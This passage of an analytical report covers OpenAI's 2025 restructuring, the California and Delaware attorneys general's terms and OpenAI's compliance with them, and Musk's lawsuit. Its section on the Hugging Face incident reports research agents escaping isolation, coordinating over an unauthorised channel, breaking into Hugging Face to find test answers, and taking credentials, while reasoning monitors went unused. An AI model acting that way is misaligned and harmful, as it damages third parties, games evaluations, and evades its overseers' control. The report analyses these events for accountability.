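The dollar growth in the nonprofit's stake overstates how much its share of OpenAI grew. Not For Private Gain calculated that $30 billion would have been between 9% and 19% of the company, depending on which of two valuations was used. At those percentages, the rise in OpenAI's value to about $500 billion would alone have raised the stake to between $45 billion and $95 billion. The remaining $35 billion or more came from a larger share. That is a lot of money for a charity, especially one that also kept some of the control it had planned to give up.

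However, the nonprofit lost its right to all profits above the investors' caps. This matters little at a valuation of $500 billion, because investors would be unlikely to reach their caps, but it matters much more if OpenAI succeeds on the scale its founders talked about. Obsolete used estimates by the economist Anton Korinek to describe a case in which OpenAI was worth $30.9 trillion. Under the caps, the nonprofit would have received the overwhelming majority of that. A 26% stake would be worth about $8 trillion, and the nonprofit would also receive an undisclosed number of shares if OpenAI's value rises tenfold within fifteen years.

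Campaigners disagreed about whether they had won. Not For Private Gain called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal but still contrary to the charitable mission. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called it "impermissible". In CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, Orson Aguilar of LatinoProsperity said that the for-profit still influenced the nonprofit that supposedly oversaw it, and that nothing meaningful had changed. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation objected that the same people could sit on both boards.

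Public Citizen thought the revised plan might be worse than the old arrangement. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would hold a stake of at least $100 billion while keeping control. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, sent the next day, argued that this would shield the company from ordinary shareholders as well as from the public, since it would answer mainly to a nonprofit that, in the group's view, it already dominated. Public Citizen wanted the attorneys general to reject the plan or at least send the money to independent charities, but they did neither.

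Much of the disagreement arises because people compare the outcome with different structures. It is better than the December 2024 proposal on all four points in the table. But compared with the structure OpenAI had from 2019, the nonprofit lost its direct management of the business, the profits above the caps and the right to govern AGI. OpenAI's first proposal was so far from the existing structure that the company could concede a lot and still get most of what it wanted.

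### What caused the changes?

The best evidence on the May reversal comes from the two sides that negotiated it. OpenAI said it decided to keep the nonprofit in control "after hearing from civic leaders" and talking to both attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says the change followed "engagement and prompting" by the attorneys general and does not mention campaigners. Although OpenAI would rather be seen as listening to the community than yielding to a threat, and an elected official would naturally like the credit, both sides agree that the attorneys general mattered.

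The phrase "civic leaders" plausibly includes the petitioners, since OpenAI's reply to the petition calls them "civic and nonprofit leaders". It could equally refer to the advisers OpenAI had appointed to its own nonprofit commission in April. The same reply said that the petitioners' legal positions echoed those of OpenAI's competitors, which suggests that the petitioners had not changed OpenAI's mind.

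The timing slightly supports the campaigners' case, since OpenAI reversed course 26 days after the petition and 18 days after Not For Private Gain's first letter. But both attorneys general had begun their inquiries months earlier, so the April letters cannot have started them. Delaware opened its review on 9 October 2024 in response to news of OpenAI's plans. According to The Markup (2025), California's attorney general had asked OpenAI to answer questions by 8 January 2025. Public Citizen's first four letters came before both inquiries, and the petitioners believed that earlier complaints, including their own, had prompted California's investigation. Delaware's account does not attribute its review to such complaints.

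Pressure from Musk is another possible explanation for the reversal. He was suing to stop the restructuring. A jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026, but OpenAI could not have known a year earlier that it would win. Altman told reporters that the lawsuit had nothing to do with the reversal, but Oreskovic plainly did not believe him. Musk's takeover bid may have mattered more. Not For Private Gain cites a Financial Times report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off a hostile buyer. If so, OpenAI was already thinking about keeping the nonprofit in control two months before the April letters, for reasons that had little to do with its mission.

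The October terms are easier to explain, because the attorneys general made them conditions of not objecting. Taylor acknowledged that OpenAI had made "several changes" as a result of the talks. It is less clear where the attorneys general got their ideas. Delaware's attorney general says she focused from the start on putting the safety mission first, keeping the nonprofit in control and treating it fairly. Campaigners asked for similar things, but any competent charity lawyer might have chosen the same priorities without their influence.

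The result also only loosely matched the campaigners' requests. In April, Not For Private Gain asked for the mission to come before profit in everything, but got this only for safety and security. It also asked for the profit caps to stay and for AGI to belong to the nonprofit, and got neither. The Charter is the best candidate for direct influence. OpenAI had left it out of its public plans in December and May, and the coalition raised it in both of its letters. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office later told the Financial Times that the Charter was "one of the key concessions that we got", but did not say that the letters had prompted the office to seek it.

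Deaths involving ChatGPT users gave the attorneys general another reason to press for safety terms in the summer of 2025. In August the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT sued OpenAI. Another user was involved in a murder-suicide in Connecticut. On 5 September, days after meeting OpenAI's lawyers in Wilmington, both attorneys general wrote to the company. According to an Associated Press report carried by the San Mateo Daily Journal, they called the deaths "unacceptable", said that OpenAI's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely, and promised to enforce that requirement.

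The deaths can't explain the reversal in May, since the lawsuit came three months later. They may well have strengthened the October terms, which give the nonprofit's safety committee power to halt a release even when the company's risk thresholds would allow it. The day before the attorneys general approved the deal, OpenAI also announced changes to how ChatGPT responds to users in mental health crises.

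OpenAI's investors affected the timing of the restructuring more than its content. According to JBizNews' *Altman Concludes Testimony in Musk Trial, Denies Nonprofit Promises*, Taylor testified that SoftBank and the investment firm Thrive Capital had made the restructuring a condition of their investments. Goldman reported that OpenAI had to finish by the end of 2025 to secure SoftBank's full $40 billion. A lawsuit by either attorney general could easily have lasted past that deadline, so even a weak case would have been expensive for OpenAI. Microsoft could also block the deal, and agreed to it on the day it closed in return for new partnership terms and a stake worth about $135 billion. Nothing suggests that Microsoft used its position to ask for a stronger nonprofit.

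A lawsuit by California was evidently possible. On the day of the deal, Altman wrote that he had told the state's attorney general two weeks earlier that OpenAI would not threaten to leave the state if he sued. OpenAI executives had reportedly told The Wall Street Journal that the company might leave. In Obsolete's view, politics mattered more than law in the end, because both attorneys general are elected and OpenAI had become very powerful, with up to $1.5 trillion in deals over the previous year and many lobbyists with close ties to California politics.

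The letters probably also had most of their effect through politics. The attorneys general had their own lawyers, but a private negotiation over a charity's corporate structure would not normally attract much attention. Letters from Nobel laureates, unions and former employees made it harder to approve a bad deal quietly, and gave the attorneys general a detailed list of what the first plan would have lost. This is an inference, and no published document shows an official changing a demand because of a letter. But it seems more likely than not that 21 months of campaigning made some difference to two elected officials who were deciding how hard to push.

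### What the campaign cost

In 2025 OpenAI's lawyers used the Musk case to subpoena at least seven nonprofits that had criticised the company, including the San Francisco Foundation, the Midas Project and Encode, an AI policy group. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel and an organiser of Not For Private Gain, said in October that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home and served him with a subpoena for his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees.

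Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's position and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics and whether they were working with him. Calvin said that Encode had no communications with Musk to hand over. Asking about funding was not unreasonable in a lawsuit with a competitor, and some opponents of the restructuring did have commercial motives. The online *List of petitions against OpenAI's for-profit move* includes one from Meta in December 2024, for example. But it is hard to see why OpenAI needed a campaigner's messages to legislators to find out whether Musk was paying him. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's own head of mission alignment, said publicly that this did not seem great.

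A small nonprofit that receives a subpoena has to pay legal fees and spend staff time responding, even if it has nothing to disclose. The subpoena may also discourage former employees from talking to campaigners, who rely on them to find out what happens inside the company.

OpenAI also approached the California coalition more gently. By May 2025 its nonprofit commission had asked all the petitioners for ideas about OpenAI's charitable work. In September OpenAI launched a $50 million fund for nonprofits and community groups, and its foundation later made grants to some of the coalition's members. Public Citizen had warned that a grant-making OpenAI nonprofit would serve the company's interests, and some of the groups best placed to complain about the foundation now have a financial reason not to. But a grant is not evidence that a group has softened its views, and a foundation might support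 these groups' work anyway.

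## What did the attorneys general secure from OpenAI, and has it kept to it?

OpenAI made about twenty commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025. A year later, it had kept most of those that outsiders can check, although its first annual report on the mission seems to be late. The most important commitments cover how OpenAI makes safety decisions, and the public knows very little about those. They were first seriously tested in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a testing environment and attacked another company.

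### What OpenAI agreed to

Most of the 28 numbered paragraphs in the California Attorney General's memorandum set out what OpenAI said it would do. In return, the attorney general agrees in paragraph 22 not to object.

Paragraph 2 keeps the nonprofit in control of the PBC through a special class of shares, called Class N. Only the nonprofit can appoint the PBC's directors, but both it and the other shareholders can remove them. Not For Private Gain reported in November 2025 that shareholders can dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. If votes are proportional to stakes and the nonprofit votes its 26% against a dismissal, about nine-tenths of the remaining shares would have to support it. Investors are therefore unlikely to remove directors the nonprofit wants to keep, and the nonprofit would choose the replacements anyway.

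The nonprofit could also give its control away. Paragraph 2 leaves its board free to give up the Class N shares. Under paragraph 7, the PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to change the mission, sell the business or create new shares that can vote on directors, but only the board's duty to the mission stops the nonprofit from approving. Paragraph 19 requires 21 days' notice to the attorney general before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a new mission for the PBC, weaker Class N rights or a move out of California. He can't veto these changes, but he could use that time to talk OpenAI out of them or ask a court to stop them.

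Paragraph 8 is the central term on safety. It says the PBC's certificate of incorporation must require directors to consider only the mission on "safety and security issues", and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders". The rule also covers decisions by the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee. Since the nonprofit is a stockholder, its wealth should not count in these decisions either. That could matter, because Not For Private Gain raised the concern that the nonprofit's right to extra shares if OpenAI grows fast enough would tempt the committee to favour speed.

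The memorandum does not define "safety issue", except to include everything the committee decides. Many decisions about an AI model involve both safety and money, such as when to release it and how much computing power to use for monitoring it. OpenAI has not said publicly which such decisions it treats as safety issues.

The committee oversees OpenAI's safety and security practices in developing and deploying models (paragraphs 9 to 11). It can halt a release or require safeguards short of that. The PBC must sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over actions related to safety and security. The committee's chair cannot sit on the PBC's board but can attend its meetings and must receive the information its directors regularly get. The memorandum names Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as the first chair. The nonprofit must notify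 the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority.

Several other paragraphs are meant to give the nonprofit the means to do this job. Paragraph 13 requires the PBC to give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff, research and technology it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. Paragraph 14 gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who, like Kolter, serves only on the nonprofit's board. Paragraph 15 requires most of the PBC's directors to be independent, but the PBC's board judges for itself whether a director's outside interests compromise her independence.

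Under paragraph 17, the PBC must publish a report at least once a year that demonstrates progress toward its mission. The attorney general's office gets more information than the public through private meetings. Under paragraph 18, a committee of the nonprofit's board must be available to meet the office twice a year, and senior people from the PBC must be available every quarter.

### Where Delaware's terms differ

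OpenAI and California's attorney general signed the memorandum, while Delaware's attorney general issued her own statement, conditional on OpenAI's commitments. Most of the differences between the two documents concern California's local interests.

Not For Private Gain (2026) compares the two texts and lists no Delaware counterpart to the paragraphs on OpenAI's headquarters and its charitable assets in California.

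Paragraph 4 of the California memorandum requires the PBC to publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". The Delaware Department of Justice's summary says that the PBC's mission "will include the PBC using the principles" in the Charter. If OpenAI left the Charter on its website and ignored it, Delaware would have a somewhat easier argument than California, but it would still have to show that OpenAI had departed from principles that leave much to judgement.

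### What the memorandum leaves out

The memorandum lists no penalties, whereas SB 53 sets fines of up to $1 million for a violation. If OpenAI broke the memorandum, the attorney general could ask the San Francisco Superior Court under paragraph 24 to order it to comply. He could also use his ordinary powers over charities. Not For Private Gain argues that he could intervene if the nonprofit's directors failed to remove PBC directors who were undermining the mission, or if the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons.

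He can no longer threaten to hold up the restructuring, which was his strongest leverage. Investors now own shares in the new company, and a court would be reluctant to undo the restructuring over a late report or a missing director. OpenAI cannot end the memorandum on its own, because paragraph 27 requires both parties to agree in writing. But a future attorney general and OpenAI could agree to end it, and the memorandum does not require them to ask a court or tell the public.

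Nobody else can enforce it. Paragraph 23 does preserve each party's rights in any other litigation, so the attorney general still has other options.

Some of the most important terms are in documents that OpenAI has not published. The committee's authority comes from a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed on 15 September 2024. The committee's approval right is in the contract between the nonprofit and the PBC, and the promise of staff and technology is in a separate services agreement. The attorney general is entitled to a copy of the contract, but the public cannot confirm what the committee can block.

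### The first year, term by term

Not For Private Gain checked OpenAI's record against each commitment in September 2026. Where there was no public information, it often marked OpenAI "presumed compliant". The table below lists compliance in those cases as unknown and updates the record to early December 2026.

| Paragraph | Commitment | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Headquarters in California | Kept | OpenAI is still in San Francisco |
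| 2 | Nonprofit appoints the PBC's directors and can remove them | Kept | It still holds the Class N shares |
| 3 | Nonprofit and PBC share an unchanged mission | Kept | No known change since the restructuring |
| 4 | Publish the Charter | Kept | Still online, with the stop-and-assist clause |
| 5, 6 | Nonprofit's directors serve the mission and its charitable purpose | Disputed | Most also owe duties to the PBC |
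| 7, 19 | Nonprofit's approval, and notice to the attorney general, for major changes | Unknown | No known change has triggered them |
| 8 | Only the mission counts in safety decisions | Disputed | The rule is in the PBC's certificate, but critics doubt that OpenAI follows it |
| 9 | Committee has a contractual approval right | Unknown | The contract is not public |
| 10 | Committee's chair stays off the PBC's board | Kept | Kolter remains chair |
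| 11 | Committee can require safeguards or halt a release | Probably kept | Kolter's testimony about delays |
| 12 | Continue reducing risks to teenagers and others | Disputed | New protections for teenagers, but also a lawsuit by Florida |
| 13 | PBC supplies staff and resources | Disputed | No sign of staff for the committee |
| 14 | Second director only on the nonprofit's board | Kept | Paul Christiano joined in September 2026 |
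| 15 | Independent majority on the PBC's board | Disputed | Several directors have business ties to OpenAI |
| 16 | Independent board committees and a policy on conflicts of interest | Unknown | OpenAI has not named the committees' members |
| 17 | Public report at least once a year | Apparently late | No report found by early December 2026 |
| 18 | Regular meetings with the attorney general | Unknown | The meetings are private |
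| 21 | Annual training for directors on both boards | Unknown | No public confirmation |

OpenAI has mostly kept the terms that outsiders can verify, which also tend to be easy to keep. An "unknown" is weak evidence either way, because nobody would expect a company to announce that its directors had attended a training session. The approval right is different because it is central to the arrangement, and OpenAI could settle most of the doubt about it by publishing a few pages of a contract.

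The annual report should be the easiest commitment to enforce, because a judge would only have to check whether it exists. The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, so on a natural reading the first report was due by 28 October 2026. OpenAI might argue that "at least annually" allows it to report after the end of its first full calendar year. The paragraph also specifies little about what a report must contain. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to cover eight topics, including what the committee knew about safety incidents and what OpenAI has done to prepare for the stop-and-assist clause. The memorandum doesn't require OpenAI to address any of them, and it could probably comply by publishing little more than promotional material about its charitable grants.

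### Who sits on the nonprofit's board

When the OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano, it also put him on the Safety and Security Committee and made him a non-voting observer on the PBC's board. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had worked at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) reports his warning that AI could soon cause a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of human control". He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Given these views, the company probably did not choose him to keep the committee compliant.

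Christiano's appointment meets Delaware's requirement, as its attorney general summarised it, that at least two directors stay off the PBC's board. California's version requires that "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the chair serve only on the nonprofit's board, and Christiano was not a director when OpenAI signed. If "current" meant in October 2025, one of the existing directors should have left the PBC's board instead. A judge would probably prefer the looser reading, since the requirement was meant to ensure two directors without divided loyalties and OpenAI now has two.

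That still leaves nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors on both boards. In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both. They run Nubank and BNY, banks that are OpenAI customers. When the nonprofit decides whether to remove a PBC director, most of the people voting are judging themselves or fellow PBC directors. Christiano and Kolter, the only two who are not on the PBC's board, can argue with the other nine but do not have the votes to overrule them.

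Their influence depends largely on the committee, which has at least used its powers. Kolter testified on 12 May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, that it had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said it had also caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review, and that OpenAI had not pushed back.

This is the best evidence that the committee does something. But Kolter, though under oath, was describing his own committee, and the public does not know which models it delayed, when, for how long or why. The committee could already delay releases before the restructuring, so if it made both requests before October 2025, they are little evidence of how the memorandum is working.

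The committee's members are part-time directors, and OpenAI has announced no staff to support them. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and most of the hires it has announced work on grantmaking. By September it still had no chief executive. At the trial Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit "a grantmaking organization" and said that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Not For Private Gain took this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders have forgotten what they promised. That seems a little unfair, since a lawyer had asked him whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, and it did not. But it is hard to see how part-time directors can check the PBC's work if everyone who understands that work reports to the PBC.

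The nonprofit has done more as a grant-maker. In March it said it would spend at least $1 billion over the next year, though $1 billion was well under 1% of its stake, then worth close to $200 billion. The memorandum sets no minimum for the nonprofit's charitable spending.

### The Hugging Face incident

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training new research models that it did not intend to release. They ran as agents, carrying out tasks on their own, and OpenAI had tried to isolate many of them from the internet and from one another. The agents found ways around both restrictions. In July, during tests of their hacking ability, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test questions.

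About 1,200 agents communicated through a channel OpenAI had not authorised, and around 700 took part in the attack. They ran code on Hugging Face's servers, took internal credentials and copied some private code. They also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls this the most severe activity of its kind the company has found from its models. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data.

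OpenAI had several warnings. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) says that an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, about six weeks before the attack. Not For Private Gain, citing OpenAI's technical report, says that on 27 June OpenAI's responders traced suspicious activity to the hacking tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day, repaired the service and resumed the tests. The people leading that response did not realise that the agents had been working together.

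The intrusion into Hugging Face began around 10 July and lasted about a weekend. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI says that its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, that it connected the alert to Hugging Face on 20 July, and that it then told Hugging Face and the public. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, says instead that OpenAI claims to have learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. On either account, OpenAI took more than a week to realise that its models had attacked another company.

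OpenAI admits that some of the early signs "should have triggered an earlier response". It had systems for monitoring its models' written reasoning, but was not running them on these tests. It estimates that the systems would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. The estimate is damaging, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing it.

Executives may also have had a more direct warning. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times investigation that found two employees had emailed top executives months earlier, worried that nobody was properly monitoring new models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible for OpenAI to release its models on time. The Times had seen some of the messages, but the account of what happened next comes from the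 workers.

### What was the committee told?

OpenAI has described the committee's role after the attack but not before it. In a 24 July statement quoted by Fortune (2026), OpenAI said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". On its website, OpenAI (2026) added that it was "regularly briefing" the committee on new restrictions and their effects, and would bring it the results of the review.

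OpenAI has not said whether anyone told the committee about the messages in May, the advice of 27 June or the decision to resume testing in July. Its August account covers events from the first message between agents to the safeguards that followed, but does not mention the committee. It is also unclear whether the two employees' warning reached any member. If the committee knew about the early signs and did nothing, its oversight was poor. If nobody told it, the approval right OpenAI promised to the attorneys general is much weaker than it appeared.

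The committee may not have had the power to stop the tests. Its best-known power is to halt a release, and OpenAI never planned to release the model mainly responsible for the attack. The committee also oversees model development, so its right to approve "actions relating to safety and security" should cover a decision to test a dangerous model, but that depends on the unpublished contract. Campaigners and journalists have understandably focused on releases, but much of the danger in this case arose before any release was planned.

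Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI's employees made several safety decisions in these months of the kind that only the mission should govern. It rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with paragraph 8. The public evidence supports little more than that, because paragraph 8 binds directors and committee members and does not mention engineers. To show a breach, the attorney general would need evidence that directors made one of these decisions, or neglected to supervise it, with the company's finances in mind.

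The reply to the two employees comes closest to such evidence, because wanting to release a model on time is at least partly a commercial motive. But the Times attributed the reply to unnamed executives, and Altman is the only executive on the PBC's board. The attorney general could ask who wrote it.

OpenAI's conduct after the attack is better evidence that it takes the mission seriously. It paused training on its latest models, locked away the model mainly responsible, and moved staff to security and safety work, at what it called "significant cost". It also worked with the research groups METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the models' behaviour and published their own findings. In November it let assessors from four outside organisations work inside the company, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security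 incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors every internal use of its models that involves tools.

The memorandum did not specifically require any of this, and no public document shows the committee ordering it. On 26 August OpenAI wrote that its largest planned training run was still on hold. Not For Private Gain says the company announced it had restarted that run two days later. The restart looks like a clear example of a decision that should go to the committee for approval, and the annual report would be a natural place to say whether the committee gave it.

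The committee also relies on people inside OpenAI to tell it when something is wrong. In October, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed safety staff involved in investigating the attack. Three former employees published a letter responding to allegations about their dismissals, and OpenAI replied with an internal memo and a public statement. The two sides disagree about the reasons for the dismissals. Even if OpenAI had good reasons, other employees may now be slower to take bad news to a director.

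### How far to trust the Report Card

The *OpenAI Report Card*, from October 2026, is harsher than Not For Private Gain. It concludes that OpenAI met the memorandum's minimum requirements on nonprofit control "but not the intent". It also accuses the company of removing safety from its mission and dismantling its safety teams.

The Report Card opens without an author's name. Its likeliest publisher is EyesOnOpenAI, the coalition that petitioned against the restructuring. The Report Card mentions a letter its writers sent to California's attorney general in May 2026, and the Economic Security Project publicised a letter from the coalition to the same attorney general. Russell reported in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that the coalition had asked the attorney general to look into a contract between OpenAI and the chipmaker Cerebras, which is one of the Report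 Card's main complaints. This doesn't prove that the coalition published the Report Card. If the coalition did, the grades come from a group that had wanted OpenAI's charitable assets moved to an independent body from the start.

Its facts about the boards are accurate, but its tone is less reliable. It says OpenAI appointed Christiano "at the last minute", but he joined on 9 September, seven weeks before the deadline.

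The claim that OpenAI removed safety from its mission is misleading. It comes from a Fortune (2026) report that the tax return OpenAI released in November 2025 described the mission without the word "safely", which earlier returns had included. A tax return describes a charity's mission to the IRS, but the legal mission is in the certificate of incorporation. In paragraph 3 of the memorandum, OpenAI promised to keep the certificate's mission the same, and Not For Private Gain found no sign that it had changed since. The omission may reflect the company's priorities, but it did not release the directors from any duty.

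The Report Card's summary also says that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring, but its longer text says the same four were dissolved over "roughly two years", a period that began before the restructuring. The Report Card says that the memorandum requires the nonprofit to staff the committee properly, whereas paragraph 13 requires the PBC to supply what the nonprofit reasonably needs and does not mention the committee's staff. That difference would matter in court, because if the nonprofit never asked for staff, the PBC may not have broken its promise, and the complaint should be against the nonprofit's directors for not asking.

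The material on conflicts of interest is better supported. According to the Report Card, Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held shares in Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it, about two months after the memorandum. Dunya News' *OpenAI says no user data breached after security issue with open-source library* confirms that lawyers showed the court a list of Altman's investments and that ten state attorneys general asked the SEC to examine OpenAI's documents before its planned share listing. Altman testified that he had stayed out of key discussions with companies in which he had invested. Recusal is the usual way to handle such a conflict, but it works less well when several leaders have similar interests. Paragraph 16 requires a conflict-of-interest policy, but OpenAI has not published the details, so outsiders cannot tell whether Altman followed it.

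### What the attorneys general have done with their powers

California investigated the attack and in November 2026 sued both the nonprofit and the PBC under consumer and nuisance law. The Attorney General's announcement, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses OpenAI of knowingly testing its models without adequate safeguards.

The complaint also suggests that the memorandum works poorly as a source of information. OpenAI promised in paragraph 18 to keep the attorney general's office informed about its operations, but he evidently still needed subpoenas. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered them mostly with blog posts and other public material, plus redacted copies of a few dozen messages. But it also says that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

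In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn that investigators who concentrate on what the models did risk building OpenAI's defence for it. They want investigators to ask about management's decisions and the environment in which OpenAI tested its models. The answers would also show whether OpenAI kept its promise about safety decisions.

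Delaware has been quieter in public. Nguyen and colleagues list several inquiries into the attack, from a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general, and the individual attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida. They do not name Delaware, although it may belong to the coalition or have raised the attack with OpenAI in private. When Delaware's attorney general approved the restructuring, she said her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that she had taken OpenAI to court.

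## Why did Elon Musk's lawsuit fail, and what does that mean for other plaintiffs?

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, sued to hold it to its founding purpose. He lost in May 2026 because a jury found that he had sued too late. No court has decided whether OpenAI broke a promise to him or to the public. But the judge had already ruled that a donor like Musk could sue, and the trial made public a lot of evidence that others can use.

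### What Musk claimed

Musk first sued in a San Francisco state court in February 2024, then started again in federal court on 5 August. By November he had expanded his complaint to 26 claims, including antitrust violations and racketeering, and added two co-plaintiffs, his company xAI and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who worked for him. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers thought the whole case would not be ready for trial until 2027 or 2028, so she set an earlier trial for the claims she considered most important to the public, those about OpenAI's nonprofit status.

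Fortune (2026) reported that Musk dropped his fraud claims just before the trial, leaving two claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman. One was breach of charitable trust, meaning that they had taken his money for a particular charitable purpose and then abandoned that purpose. The other was unjust enrichment, meaning that they had unfairly kept a benefit at his expense. Musk also accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting the breach.

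Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit company. According to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), he also wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit, not to him. His damages expert traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to his donations, about 3,500 times what he gave.

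Published figures for Musk's donations to OpenAI range from $38 million to $45 million. Fortune (2025) reported "around $45 million", and in March 2025 the judge put them at more than $44 million, in line with the loss Musk claimed. The $38 million figure is more reliable because the judge itemised it in January 2026, after the two sides exchanged evidence. Musk paid $12.7 million for OpenAI's offices between September 2016 and September 2020. The other $25 million or so came in quarterly gifts of $5 million in 2016 and 2017.

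### Did the donations create a trust?

A charity can spend an ordinary gift on any of its purposes, but a gift for a specific purpose can create a charitable trust, with the donor as its legal "settlor". Musk said he had given on the conditions that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and would open source its technology. He had no signed agreement, so he relied on emails.

In late 2024 Musk asked for a preliminary injunction to stop OpenAI's conversion until the trial. Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused in March 2025. She called Musk's chances of proving a trust "a toss-up" in her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), and that was not enough for an injunction. Emails showed Altman and Brockman reassuring Musk about the nonprofit, but there was also evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit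 himself.

The judge was more sympathetic to the rest of Musk's argument. If there was a trust, she wrote, fairness favoured Musk, and using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit would cause "significant and irreparable harm". In *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision*, Lovely took this as a sign that a plaintiff with clear standing could succeed with the claim. But the judge had accepted Musk's standing in a footnote. She doubted whether a trust existed, and another donor with equally vague emails would have the same problem.

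Gonzalez Rogers (2025) ruled on 1 May, in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, that the emails were not an express contract. She let Musk argue that the parties' conduct had created an implied contract, a claim he later dropped in favour of unjust enrichment. She dismissed his false advertising claim. Musk could not plausibly claim that OpenAI's launch announcement had misled him, because he had helped write it and had agreed to provide funding months earlier.

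OpenAI reversed its restructuring plan four days later. Daily Journal's *OpenAI drops plans to convert company to a for-profit business* described the reversal as following an early win for Musk, though OpenAI had been talking to the attorneys general for months.

In October OpenAI (2025) asked the judge to decide the case without a trial. It argued that donors cannot enforce a charitable trust, and that Musk had not made the cash donations himself. He had given partly through YC.org, which received donations on OpenAI's behalf before it had its own tax exemption, and partly through donor-advised funds. A donor to such a fund gives up ownership of the money but can recommend which charities receive it.

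On 15 January 2026, Gonzalez Rogers, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, rejected both arguments in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. She relied on *Holt*, on a 2005 case in which a donor sued over an endowed chair at UCLA's medical school, and on the current *Restatement* of trust law, which lists settlors among those who can sue. Musk did not lose standing by giving through the funds, because they had passed on his money as he asked. She also held that he could sue under section 5142 of the Corporations Code even though OpenAI is a Delaware corporation, because its main activities, its charitable assets and the alleged breaches were all in California.

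OpenAI argued that Musk had made a general gift in support of its mission. The judge replied that a donor's condition can overlap with what a charity already does. For example, a gift to a research hospital "to support medical research" can create a trust, and so could a gift to an open-source nonprofit on condition that it stay one. She left the trial to decide whether Musk had set that condition, and so whether a trust existed.

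### Why the attorney general stayed out

Musk and Zilis also accused OpenAI's leaders of self-dealing, or using a charity for transactions that benefit its own directors. Under section 5233 of the Corporations Code, a private plaintiff can bring that claim only if the attorney general is a party to the case. Musk asked the attorney general to join as a plaintiff and, when he did not respond, named him as a defendant.

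The attorney general then asked to be dismissed from the case. He gave two reasons, according to MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025): the Eleventh Amendment generally protects states from lawsuits in federal court, and Musk's complaint did not state a claim against him. His request was procedural, and he did not take OpenAI's side. The judge never had to rule on his immunity, because she had already dismissed the self-dealing claim on the ground that neither Musk nor Zilis was still a director.

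In April 2025 California's attorney general also refused to let Musk and Zilis sue on the public's behalf, according to a letter OpenAI filed with its *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). GuruFocus' *California Declines to Join Elon Musk's Lawsuit Against OpenAI as Dispute Deepens* (2025) reports that he did not think joining the case would serve the public interest and saw a possible conflict in Musk's $97 billion bid for OpenAI's assets. That concern is sensible, because someone who sues in the name of the people of California shouldn't also be trying to buy the charity's property.

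### The trial and the time limit

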